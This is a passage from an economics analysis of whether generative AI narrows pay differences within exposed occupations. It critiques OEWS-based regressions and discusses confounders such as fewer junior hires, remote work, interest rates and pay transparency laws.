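To make the years comparable, IPUMS recommends applying the lowest top-code value to every month in a study. In the lawyers example, using $2,884.61 throughout gives a CV of 0.16 in both periods, which correctly shows no change. However, this method hides any real change among the highest earners. A researcher can also use the 90/10 ratio. Top-coding does not affect it if fewer than a tenth of the occupation's workers are above the limit in every period, but many highly paid occupations will not meet that condition.

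Rounding matters less. The Census Bureau's new rules, set out in *Disclosure Avoidance of Hourly Earnings*, round nearly all hourly pay below $30 to the nearest 5 cents, pay from $30 to $49.99 to the nearest 25 cents, and higher pay to the nearest 50 cents. IPUMS reports that weekly pay is rounded to the nearest $2 up to $1,199 and to the nearest $10 from there up to $1,999, so the error at $1,000 a week is at most 0.1%. Rounding can move a percentile slightly, but by far too little to be mistaken for the effects that Chen and Meng predict.

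### What is the price of a task?

*Task-level pay* is the price of one task. If a translator charges $200 for a document, the invoice shows the task's price, but a support agent who earns $50,000 a year has no separate prices for answering tickets and training colleagues.

Even when the price of a job is recorded, hourly pay depends on how long the job takes. If the translator spends ten hours on the document and charges $200, she earns $20 an hour. If AI halves the time and competition pushes the price down to $140, her hourly pay rises to $28. A study of the spread of prices could therefore reach a different conclusion from a study of the spread of hourly earnings. Freelancers are largely absent from US employer records, because state unemployment insurance does not cover self-employed people.

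For employees, economists have to infer how much the labor market pays for each kind of work. Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, start from a model in which each worker is better at some tasks than others. In simplified form, the pay of worker i in occupation j is:

log pay = aⱼ + λⱼ₁sᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂sᵢ₂ + … + uᵢ

Here aⱼ is the occupation's base pay, sᵢ₁ is the worker's skill at task 1, λⱼ₁ is how much the occupation rewards that skill, and uᵢ covers everything else about the worker. The reward for a skill can differ between occupations because workers have to take a whole job and cannot sell each task separately to the highest bidder.

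Autor and Handel surveyed workers about their tasks. Tasks differed considerably among people in the same occupation and helped predict who earned more. A score based on the assumption that all customer-support agents do the same tasks misses these differences.

People choose occupations partly by what they are good at. Strong writers go into occupations where writing pays well, so a simple regression of pay on tasks mixes the reward for writing with the writers' ability. It therefore does not estimate how much more a randomly chosen worker would earn by doing more writing.

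AI can make this selection problem worse by changing who stays in the occupation. Suppose three writers have skill levels of 1, 2 and 3, and hourly pay is $20 plus $10 per level. They earn $30, $40 and $50, so the ratio of highest to lowest pay is 1.67. With AI, pay becomes $24 plus $6 per level, so they earn $30, $36 and $42, and the ratio falls to 1.40. But if the most skilled writer leaves for another occupation that pays $45, the remaining two earn $30 and $36, and the ratio is 1.20. A researcher who compared the ratios before and after AI would overstate how far the reward for skill had fallen.

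Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2011), in *Occupational Tasks and Changes in the Wage Structure*, developed a method that needs only the distribution of pay in each occupation. For each occupation, they relate the change in log pay at each percentile to the initial log pay at that percentile:

change in log payⱼ(q) = aⱼ + bⱼ × initial log payⱼ(q) + c(q) + error

The term c(q) captures changes at percentile q common to all occupations. A negative bⱼ means that, apart from those common changes, pay grew faster at the bottom of the occupation than at the top. If bⱼ were −0.2 and there were no common changes, a 90/10 pay ratio of 2.33 would fall to about 1.97. A second regression tests whether aⱼ and bⱼ are related to the occupation's tasks. A researcher could use it to test whether bⱼ is more negative in occupations whose tasks are more exposed to AI.

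This approach suits public data, but it measures a change in the reward for skill only if the mix of workers in each occupation stays the same. The workers at the 10th percentile in 2022 and in 2026 may be different people with different abilities. If the occupation stops hiring beginners, the bottom percentiles rise and bⱼ becomes negative even if no individual's pay changes. Following the same workers over time helps, although it leaves out beginners who were never hired.

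### From output gaps to pay gaps

Suppose one agent produces 2.33 times as much as another, and AI narrows that ratio to 1.80. The more productive agent's salary falls from $60,000 to $58,000, while the other's stays at $50,000. Measured in logs, the output gap shrinks by 0.26 and the pay gap by 0.034. The pass-through is therefore 0.034/0.26, or about 13%.

If workers earn a fixed amount per ticket, a change in their relative output changes their relative earnings by the same proportion, so pass-through is 100%. Most employees' pay is less closely tied to output. On a pay scale, everyone in the same grade with the same seniority may earn the same, so there is no pay gap between them for AI to narrow. A collective agreement that raises everyone's pay by 3% leaves relative pay unchanged, whatever happens to output.

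Individual bargaining lets pay adjust more but does not guarantee that it will. Most workers in the occupations Humlum and Vestergaard study negotiate with their employers every year, so employers can regularly change pay. But a strong worker's bargaining position depends partly on offers from other firms, which may not know that AI has narrowed that worker's lead in output. The pay gap can then persist until the wider market adjusts.

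Pay can also fail to reflect individual output when people work in teams. If three engineers build one product, their manager may see only the joint result and pay everyone the same bonus. AI could then narrow the differences in their individual output without changing their relative pay.

AI could also weaken the link between skill and pay through promotions, without changing the spread of pay. Suppose a company always promotes one agent in ten to a job that pays $20,000 more. If AI makes agents' work look more alike, managers may choose less accurately whom to promote, but they still promote one in ten, so the spread of pay stays the same. Output records from before AI would help reveal the weaker link, which would not show up in pay records alone.

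Chen and Meng use "pass-through" to mean the sharing of a firm's profits with its workers. In their model, a worker's pay is a premium that depends on the firm plus a reward for the worker's own ability. They set the response of the firm's premium to its profits at 0.20, from an empirical range of 0.07 to 0.25, so a 10% rise in profits raises pay by about 2%. This figure does not measure how much of a narrowing in workers' output reaches their pay. Their calibration of a 21% fall in the spread of pay assumes that all of it does.

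The two mechanisms can have opposite effects on pay differences. Suppose two firms each employ two agents, on $45,000 and $55,000. AI narrows the gap in both firms to $48,000 and $52,000, so the CV within each firm falls from 0.10 to 0.04. One firm's profits also triple, and a response of 0.20 raises its agents' pay by about 25%, to roughly $59,800 and $64,800. Across all four agents, the CV rises from 0.10 to 0.12. National statistics for the occupation would show pay becoming less equal, although it became more equal within both firms. Separating these effects requires records that identify each agent's employer.

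## Why do simple regressions of pay dispersion on AI exposure fail?

The US government publishes pay percentiles for hundreds of occupations every year, so the easiest test of the prediction needs no private employer records. Chen and Meng ran this test on 635 occupations in the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a large survey of employers. They regressed the logarithm of each occupation's 90/10 pay ratio on Felten and colleagues' AI exposure score. If AI narrows pay differences within occupations, the coefficient on exposure should be negative, but it was positive in all five regressions.

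| Outcome | Controls | Coefficient | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log 90/10 ratio in 2023 | None | +0.109 | 0.008 | 0.21 |
| Log 90/10 ratio in 2023 | Median wage, occupation group | +0.034 | 0.016 | 0.52 |
| Change from 2019 to 2023 | None | +0.017 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Change from 2019 to 2023 | Change in median wage | +0.017 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Change from 2019 to 2023 | Change in median wage, occupation group | +0.010 | 0.008 | 0.16 |

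### Comparing occupations in a single year

The first regression compares different occupations in 2023. Its coefficient means that an occupation one unit higher on the exposure score (about one standard deviation) has a 90/10 ratio about 11.5% larger on average, for example 2.60 instead of 2.33.

A gap like this would exist without AI. Lawyers score high on exposure, and their pay ranges from a public defender's salary to a senior corporate lawyer's. Cashiers score low, and many earn close to the minimum wage. Chen and Meng give the same explanation, that exposed occupations are disproportionately professional ones, where pay has always varied more.

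About 85% of the 2023 association between AI exposure and pay dispersion already existed in 2019, years before ChatGPT was released. This follows from the two reported coefficients, 0.109 for 2023 and 0.017 for the change since 2019. When two regressions use the same occupations and the same exposure score, with no controls, the coefficient for the change equals the 2023 coefficient minus the 2019 one. The 2019 coefficient must therefore have been 0.109 − 0.017 = 0.092.

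The second regression adds each occupation's median wage and an indicator for each of the 22 major occupation groups. It compares lawyers with paralegals instead of with cashiers, and the coefficient falls by about two-thirds. Chen and Meng attribute the whole reduction to the group indicators, but the median wage was added at the same time and may account for part of it. The groups are also broad, with cashiers and stockbrokers both in sales.

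### Comparing changes over time

The other three regressions use the change in each occupation's log ratio between 2019 and 2023, which removes permanent differences such as lawyers' wide pay range. This is a difference-in-differences (DiD) comparison with a continuous exposure score in place of two groups, so it assumes that, without AI, the spread of pay would have followed parallel trends in more and less exposed occupations.

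The log ratio fell by 0.102 in the average occupation. The coefficient on exposure is +0.017, so the predicted change is −0.085 for an occupation one unit above average exposure and −0.119 for one a unit below. Pay dispersion fell at both levels, but by less in the exposed occupations. Chen and Meng instead describe the exposed occupations as having had slightly larger increases in dispersion.

With occupation groups added, the estimate is +0.010, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.006 to +0.026, which is too imprecise to rule out a small narrowing caused by AI. Adding the groups more than doubles the standard error because it removes comparisons between groups, such as legal work and food preparation, where exposure differs most. Chen and Meng also found more narrowing in occupations with more tasks that AI could take over, but that result was not statistically significant.

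The way the government builds the data is a more basic problem than the short period and missing adoption data that Chen and Meng blame.

### Most of the 2023 data predate ChatGPT

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys more than 180,000 workplaces every May and about as many every November. It combines six of these rounds, called *panels*, to get enough data on small occupations. According to the Bureau's *Technical Notes for May 2023 OEWS Estimates*, the 2023 figures combine the six panels from November 2020 through May 2023.

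The history page of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* gives the panels' reference dates as May 12 and November 12. The November 2022 panel therefore describes pay 18 days before ChatGPT's release, which leaves only the May 2023 panel. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey Methods and Reliability Statement* for that year lists the size of each panel, and the share collected after the release is:

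188,045 / 1,114,948 = 16.9%

The effective share may be somewhat higher, because the Bureau gives newer responses more weight when it predicts pay at workplaces that didn't respond. About 695,000 of the country's 8.6 million workplaces responded, and the Bureau predicts pay at each of the others from (usually) ten similar workplaces that did. A response from the current panel gets a time score of 1, and the score falls by one-sixth for each panel further back. If the ten workplaces were alike in every other way and spread evenly over the six panels, the newest panel would get 1/3.5, or 29%, of the weight.

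If AI had cut the log ratio in an exposed occupation by 0.10 by May 2023, the published figure would have fallen by roughly 0.017 at a share of 16.9%, or 0.029 at 29%. A cut of 0.10 was unlikely within five and a half months, since many employers review salaries only once a year.

The Bureau updates older wages for average pay growth, but this leaves the old inequality among them unchanged. For the 2023 estimates, it estimated average pay growth for each major occupation group and multiplied every older wage in the group by the same factor. Suppose two support agents earned $15 and $35 an hour in November 2020 and the factor is 1.12. The updated wages are $16.80 and $39.20, and the ratio between them is still 2.33. The 2019 estimates have the same feature, because each occupation's older wages moved with the average for a broader group, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical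 Notes for May 2019 OES Estimates*.

Pooling also affects the event study that Chen and Meng propose for 2015 to 2028. If each panel counts equally, half of the May 2024 data come from after ChatGPT's release, as do five-sixths of the May 2025 data and all of the May 2026 data. A sudden effect would therefore look gradual. The Bureau usually publishes its estimates the following spring, so the first estimates based entirely on data from after the release should appear in 2027.

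### The method changed between the two years

The 2019 and 2023 estimates share no panels, which makes them easier to compare than estimates from neighboring years, but the Bureau calculated them differently.

For 2019, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational wage survey sorted most workers into 12 pay bands and assumed that those within a band were spread evenly across it. Since the May 2022 estimates, it has used the actual wages employers report, where available. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* (2020) illustrates the effect of the bands with ten secretaries who earn $9, $10, $12, $12, $13, $13, $14, $14, $16 and $17 an hour.

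| | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From pay bands, as in 2019 | $9.25 | $16.75 | 1.81 | 0.594 |
| From actual wages, as in 2023 | $9.50 | $16.50 | 1.74 | 0.552 |

The log ratio falls by 0.042 although nobody's pay has changed. That is about two and a half times the coefficient of 0.017. An example with only ten workers exaggerates the problem, and in other occupations the error could be in the opposite direction.

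A shift affects the coefficient on exposure only if it varies with exposure. It plausibly does, because many people in low-paid occupations, which tend to be less exposed, earn exactly the legal minimum and so are not spread evenly across a pay band.

The 2019 estimates also mix two versions of the government's list of occupations, while the 2023 estimates use only the newer one. In late 2017, the Bureau stopped asking many employers to sort their own staff into occupations and had its own specialists do it instead. Two of the six panels behind the 2019 estimates predate this change. An occupation can therefore have the same name in both years but contain a different mix of jobs.

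The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists these problems in its *Frequently Asked Questions* and says that it "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis." It has also produced trial estimates, described in its *Survey Methods and Reliability Statement for MB3 Research Estimates*, that apply the newer modeling to earlier panels. These might give a closer baseline for 2019, but they do not include the 2022 switch to actual wages.

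### Pay narrowed in low-wage work for other reasons

The average fall of 0.102 in the log 90/10 ratio is large, taking the ratio from 2.33 to 2.10, a drop of 9.7%. AI cannot explain much of it, because only one panel came after ChatGPT's release. For that panel to account for the whole fall, its log ratio would have had to drop by 0.102/0.169 = 0.60, taking the ratio from 2.33 to about 1.27 in less than six months. Even if the panel had a weight of 29%, its ratio would have had to drop to about 1.63.

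A better explanation is competition for low-paid workers after the pandemic. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found rapid pay growth among young workers without a college education, concentrated among those who changed employers. Employers who had been able to pay little because their staff had few alternatives now had to match other offers. Across states, a tighter labor market came to predict both faster real wage growth among low-paid workers and a narrower overall spread of pay. Autor and colleagues estimated in the 2023 version that the narrowing had offset about a third of the previous four decades' rise in the log 90/10 gap, and revised this to about a quarter in the April 2024 version.

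This matters for the regression because low-paid occupations tend to be less exposed to AI. Suppose packers are one unit below average exposure and programmers one unit above. At first the packers' 10th and 90th percentiles are $12 and $20 an hour. Competition raises the lower figure to $14, so their log ratio falls by 0.154. Meanwhile AI really does narrow programmers' pay, and their log ratio falls by 0.05. A regression on these two occupations gives:

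(−0.050 + 0.154) / 2 = +0.052 per unit of exposure

The true effect of AI in this example is −0.025 per unit. The regression gets the sign wrong because pay differences among the packers narrowed more, for a reason unrelated to AI.

A much smaller bias in the real data would be enough to produce a coefficient of +0.017 even if AI had no effect. Pay dispersion would only have to fall by 0.017 more for each unit of lower exposure, which is about a sixth of the average fall.

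It is less certain that this happened. Autor and colleagues measured inequality across the whole workforce, and some of the narrowing they found may be between occupations, which would leave the ratios within them unchanged. Chen and Meng's estimates are weak evidence either way. Their coefficient falls from 0.017 to 0.010 when they compare occupations within the same group, as we would expect if low-paid groups narrowed more, but the second estimate is too imprecise to show that the two differ. Controlling for growth in the median wage does not change the result, but this is a poor test because the pressure was on the lowest wages, not the median.

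Two checks with the same public data would be more informative. First, a researcher could run the regression separately for changes in the 10th and the 90th percentile. The coefficient for the ratio equals the 90th-percentile coefficient minus the 10th-percentile coefficient. If the result comes from fast growth in the 10th percentile of less exposed occupations, competition for low-paid workers is the more likely cause. Second, the researcher could replace 2023 with 2022. All six panels in the May 2022 estimates predate ChatGPT, and those estimates already use actual wages. A coefficient near +0.017 for 2019 to 2022 would have to come from something other than chatbots.

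More data will not solve the problem. Dube reports in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that most of the narrowing had lasted through November 2025, and that it looks stronger after adjusting for workers' age, education and gender. Because the OEWS carries old pay ratios forward for up to three years, published pay gaps in low-paid occupations could keep narrowing well after the actual gaps had stopped. An event study would then understate any equalizing effect of AI. The bias could also reverse. Real pay at the bottom hardly grew in 2025, and Dube warns that the gains of the lowest-paid are the most vulnerable if hiring slows. If their pay fell behind, pay gaps would widen in less exposed work, and a regression would make AI falsely appear to equalize pay in exposed work. Other shocks after 2022, such as changes in interest rates, raise similar problems.

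### An earlier study found the opposite sign

*Artificial intelligence and wage inequality* (Alexandre Georgieff, 2024) found the opposite association across 36 occupations in 19 mostly high-income OECD countries between 2014 and 2018. The OECD's *What impact has AI had on wage inequality?* summarizes the results. In occupations with one standard deviation more exposure, about the difference between managers and sales workers, the 90/10 ratio of hourly pay grew 1.5 percentage points less. The decline in inequality was largest among managers and among business, legal and engineering professionals. Exposure was not associated with average wage growth, and pay gaps between men and women or between younger and older workers did not narrow in the same way.

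The OECD reports that the association with the 90/10 ratio remains statistically significant with "a number of controls for other factors," which its summary does not name. It also says that minimum-wage rises drove much of the pay growth in low-paid occupations during these years. These rises alone would tend to narrow pay differences in less exposed work and push the coefficient upward, as in the packers example, so they are unlikely to explain a negative coefficient. Selection is a more serious possibility, because weaker performers may have left exposed occupations when they could not adapt to new tools. The OECD says it is hard to tell whether the relationship is causal.

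Chatbots did not cause this result, because the data end four years before ChatGPT's release, when AI adoption was low. Chen and Meng's theory relies on AI giving everyone the same draft to edit, but few workers in 2018 had a system that could write one. The result may be better evidence of a difference in trends. If pay gaps within exposed occupations were narrowing relative to those in other occupations before generative AI, a simple before-and-after comparison that starts in 2022 could attribute the continuation of that trend to AI.

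The two coefficients also measure different things. Georgieff's data have only 36 occupations, so each one combines different jobs. Lawyers and librarians both fall under "legal, social and cultural professionals," so if librarians' pay rises toward lawyers', Georgieff's measure of inequality falls. In the US data they are separate occupations, and the same change would leave the pay ratio within each unchanged. The studies also cover different countries and years, and neither has data on who used AI.

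Over four years, the spread of pay in exposed occupations drifted by about 1.5% relative to other occupations in one study and by about 1.7% in the opposite direction in the other, with little or no generative AI use in either dataset. Later data will contain similar drift, and researchers have to separate it from the effect of AI before they can interpret the sign of a coefficient.

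## What else could change the spread of pay in exposed occupations?

Even with accurate pay records and a good exposure score, a researcher could find that pay became more equal in exposed occupations when AI had not helped weaker workers catch up. The simplest explanation would be that employers hired fewer beginners.

### Fewer juniors, narrower pay

Suppose an occupation has 30 junior, 50 mid-level and 20 senior workers, with log pay of 10.0, 10.5 and 11.0 (about $22,000, $36,300 and $59,900 a year). Average log pay is 10.45, and the log variance is:

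0.30 × 0.45² + 0.50 × 0.05² + 0.20 × 0.55² = 0.1225

Ten juniors then leave and the employers do not replace them. Average log pay among the remaining 90 workers is 10.5, and the log variance is:

(20 × 0.5² + 50 × 0² + 20 × 0.5²) / 90 = 0.1111

The variance falls by about 9% and the coefficient of variation (CV) by about 6%, from 0.357 to 0.334, although nobody's pay has changed. The 90/10 ratio stays the same because the worker at the 10th percentile is still a junior and the one at the 90th is still a senior.

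Losing juniors can also widen the spread. Removing a few workers lowers the variance of log pay only if their log pay is more than one standard deviation from the mean. Juniors in the example meet this condition, because they are 0.45 below the mean and the standard deviation is 0.35. But in a call center with the same pay at each level and 70 juniors, 20 mid-level workers and 10 seniors, juniors are only 0.20 below the mean and the standard deviation is 0.33. If 20 juniors leave, the variance rises from 0.110 to 0.125.

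US payroll records suggest that exposed occupations are employing fewer young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The gap came from reduced hiring, as young workers did not leave exposed occupations at a higher rate than before.

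This probably has a modest effect on the spread of pay. If all 30 juniors in the example were aged 22 to 25, a 19% fall in their number would lower the variance by 4.6%. But this age group makes up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. If only ten of the juniors were that young, the variance would fall by 1.3%. A change of that size could not produce the 21% fall in the CV that Chen and Meng predict, but it could account for a small estimated effect.

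The employment gap is also smaller in some other data. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the payroll sample, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that the difference between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

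AI may not have caused the fall in young workers' employment. Meng and Chen used government employment records to compare young workers with older ones in more and less exposed industries. By late 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% on this relative measure. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession. The same change in workforce composition would therefore have affected a study of pay dispersion in either downturn.

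If AI reduced the hiring of juniors, the occupation's narrower spread of pay is an effect of AI, but it is not evidence that weaker workers caught up with stronger ones.

One check is to hold the mix of workers constant. Counting each of the 20 remaining juniors one and a half times restores the original mix, and the variance returns to 0.1225. This works only if the remaining juniors resemble those who left. If the ten missing juniors had log pay of 9.8 and the other 20 had 10.1, the original variance would be 0.1285, but reweighting the remaining workers would give 0.0976, a false fall of 24%. Comparing new hires' grades, work-test scores or previous pay before and after AI would help show whether employers had become choosier.

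Following the same people over time also prevents a drop in hiring from affecting the measured spread of pay, but their pay gaps still change as they gain experience and win promotions. So researchers need to compare this change with the change in a similar group followed for the same length of time before AI.

### The same job title, more experience

Employers can also change whom they hire without changing the name of the job. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, studied US online job ads for software developers. The average experience required rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. To find out why, Westby and colleagues first held the mix of job titles constant and let the requirements for each title change, then did the reverse. Higher requirements within the same titles accounted for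 about 0.35 years, and changes in the mix of titles for about 0.01.

In the year after ChatGPT's release, job ads listing three years of experience or less also fell by about 14% relative to ads listing more. This relative fall was larger than in other computing occupations, and mechanical engineering had no clear break, so a general decline in junior technical hiring is a less likely explanation. However, job ads don't show whom employers hired.

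Suppose a company's software engineers have between zero and ten years of experience, spread evenly, and each year adds 0.04 to log pay. Experience then contributes 0.0133 to the variance of log pay. If the company stops employing anyone with less than two years of experience, the contribution falls to 0.0085, a drop of 36%, and average pay rises by about 4%. Comparing people with the same job title would not remove this false narrowing, because the remaining engineers have the same title as those who left. A researcher needs each worker's years of experience, from personnel records or résumés, to compare pay among people with the same title and similar experience.

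### Harder work for the people who remain

In the earlier example, the output gap between two support agents widened when a chatbot took most of the easy tickets. A change in task mix can widen pay gaps in the same way.

Suppose two freelance translators each translate as many routine manuals as legal contracts. A manual pays $100 and takes either of them two hours. A contract pays $200 and takes the faster translator four hours and the slower one eight. For a manual and a contract together, the faster translator earns $300 in six hours, or $50 an hour, and the slower one earns $300 in ten hours, or $30 an hour. Customers then start using AI for the manuals, which leaves the translators with only contracts. They now earn $50 and $25 an hour, so the ratio of their hourly pay rises from 1.67 to 2.

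This widening could hide an equalizing effect of AI on each contract. The bias would go the other way if AI took over the tasks on which workers differ most. Comparing earnings on the same kind of document would reveal the problem, since the ratio for contracts stayed at 2.

Some evidence suggests that task mixes are changing. Westby and colleagues cite research finding that the online freelance jobs that remain after the spread of generative AI tend to be more complex. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that employers increasingly remove AI-exposed tasks from ads for junior jobs within the same occupation. Junior and senior workers' tasks may therefore differ more than before, and a change in the pay gap between them could reflect that difference. To detect this among salaried staff, a researcher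 would need job descriptions or time records from both periods.

### Remote work

The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those in which people can work from home, and remote work may also have changed how employers value juniors. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning. A junior then takes up more of a senior colleague's time and takes longer to become a productive senior, so employers have less reason to hire juniors.

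Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job ads from the US, UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measured an occupation's remote-work exposure by the share of its ads in 2021–22 that offered at least one day a week of remote or hybrid work. They used Eloundou and colleagues' scores for AI exposure. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77.

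They then used difference-in-differences (DiD) to compare occupations with different levels of each exposure, before the pandemic and in 2023–25. Studied separately, each exposure predicted a similar decline in junior hiring. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure. When they included both exposures at once, most of the apparent effect of AI disappeared. The table gives their estimates for a difference of one standard deviation, comparing occupations within states or similar regions.

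| Outcome | Exposure | Studied alone | Studied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of new hires (percentage points) | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Gap between senior and junior starting pay (log points) | Remote work | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| | AI | +3.4 | −0.5 |

The last two rows bear directly on pay dispersion. After accounting for remote work, the estimated effect of AI on the pay gap between seniors and juniors is close to zero. Looking only at AI exposure would suggest that AI had widened the gap. In a second comparison, within firms, accounting for remote work changes the estimate from +4.8 to −1.6 log points (a log point is roughly 1%). Revelio estimated some of these salaries, so the sizes are uncertain.

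Remote work could bias a study of spread in either direction, because it can reduce the number of juniors and lower their relative pay. In the example with 100 workers, losing ten juniors cut the variance from 0.1225 to 0.1111. If the remaining juniors' log pay also falls by 0.07, the variance is 0.1275, slightly higher than at the start.

Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion. When they controlled for Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure, their estimate of the relative decline in young workers' employment fell from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement may come from the data or from the definition of a junior. The payroll study defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used Revelio's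 seniority levels.

Unemployment data do not settle the question either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. It did find some evidence linking unemployment to the availability of remote work.

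A useful check would compare occupations that are more exposed to AI than to remote work, or the reverse. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks have relatively high AI exposure but mostly cannot work from home. Family therapists and mental health social workers often can work from home but have relatively low AI exposure. If AI narrows pay differences, they should narrow among the tellers and clerks. Remote work is a more plausible cause if they narrow among the therapists instead.

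### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the rate rises explain the decline in young workers' employment better than AI does.

Iscenko and Curto Millet base their main argument on timing. Job ads in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the fall in young workers' employment had happened by June 2023. They consider it implausible that companies had reorganized their work around AI by then, because OpenAI didn't release the business version of ChatGPT until that August.

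They add that exposed occupations are concentrated in industries they consider sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

A general hiring freeze also shrinks the youngest age group automatically. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26, no new 22-year-olds join, and the 22–25 group shrinks by 25%. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

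High interest rates would probably narrow the spread of pay in exposed occupations, and a study could wrongly attribute this to AI. Having fewer juniors would usually reduce the spread, and smaller bonuses in finance and technology would lower the highest earnings. The bias could reverse when rates fall and hiring recovers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to rates. On this measure, AI-exposed occupations are less sensitive on average, because construction and similar work is highly sensitive to rates but has little AI exposure. Controlling for rate sensitivity changes their estimate only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The employment gap also kept widening after rates had peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. They also found no meaningful change in the rate at which young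 workers aged out of the group.

The control for sensitivity to interest rates may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work, because its estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods. Meng and Chen tried a different measure of sensitivity but found that it performed poorly, and they could not rule out interest rates as an explanation.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen control for each firm's overall employment changes and find that the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. Interest rates may therefore account for more of the change in 2022 and 2023, and AI for more of the change after that.

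Iscenko and Curto Millet also report that ads for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which seems to conflict with what Westby and colleagues found. Both teams used ads collected by Lightcast, but Westby and colleagues studied only software developers and defined junior jobs by the years of experience required. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's categories, which the company infers from job titles and descriptions. If employers kept a job's title but asked for more experience, Westby and colleagues could count the ad as senior while Iscenko and Curto Millet still counted it as junior.

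Researchers studying pay dispersion can check for interest-rate effects with monthly or quarterly data that start well before March 2022. A narrowing that begins that spring, or reverses as rates fall, would suggest that interest rates caused it. Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations within the same industry would also help, because their employers face more similar borrowing costs.

### Pay transparency laws and minimum wages

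Several US states and cities now require employers to include a pay range in job ads. New York City's law took effect on November 1, 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT's release, and laws in California and Washington State followed on January 1, 2023. A researcher using an event study could easily mistake the effects of these laws for those of AI.

Suppose two accountants at the same company earn $70,000 and $90,000. Under a pay-transparency law, the company advertises a similar job with a salary range of $80,000 to $95,000. The lower-paid accountant asks for a raise to $80,000 and gets it, so the ratio between their salaries falls from 1.29 to 1.13. Such laws probably matter more in exposed occupations, where more people negotiate their own salaries, so they are likely to make AI appear to narrow pay when it hasn't. Employers could also respond by giving smaller raises to their best-paid staff,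 in which case average pay might hardly change.

Minimum-wage increases bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Like the competition for low-paid workers after the pandemic, they narrow pay differences mainly in less exposed occupations, which can hide a narrowing caused by AI. But in low-paid occupations that are highly exposed, such as customer service, they narrow pay differences in the exposed group, which can make AI's narrowing effect look larger than it is.

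Both kinds of law vary by state, so a researcher can run the DiD separately in states that changed their laws and states that did not. If AI is responsible, pay differences should narrow in exposed occupations in both groups of states. For transparency laws, this comparison may understate the laws' effect, because a national employer may publish pay ranges everywhere once a few states require them. For minimum wages, the researcher can also leave out occupations where many people earn close to the legal minimum.

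### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Exposed occupations were already on a different path before 2022. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose between 2018–19 and mid-2020 by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. By November 2022 it had fallen back to about its 2018–19 relative level, and by June 2026 it had fallen another 17 points.

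A study of pay starting in mid-2020 would compare later years with a time when exposed occupations had unusually many young workers. Pay could look more equal later just because those workers left. The US and OECD data drifted in opposite directions before chatbots were widely used, which suggests that a trend in pay itself could bias the results either way.

The first check is an event study of the spread of pay, starting before the pandemic. Meng and Chen used two more checks in their work on employment. They repeated their comparison for 30 periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–09 recession, and the recent decline was well outside the usual range. They also reassigned exposure scores at random among industries. When they did so only within broad sectors, a result at least as large as the real one appeared about 12% of the time, too often to rule out chance by the usual 5%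 standard. A researcher could apply both checks to the spread of pay, and use sensitivity analysis to find how large a continuing trend would have to be to overturn the result.

### Spillovers into the comparison group

If young people cannot find work in exposed occupations, some will look elsewhere, and pay in the comparison group will change too. Suppose the ten juniors from the first example move to a less exposed occupation that also began with 30 juniors, 50 mid-level workers and 20 seniors on the same pay. The variance falls from 0.1225 to 0.1111 in the occupation they leave and rises from 0.1225 to 0.1281 in the one they join. The DiD is:

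(0.1111 − 0.1225) − (0.1281 − 0.1225) = −0.0170

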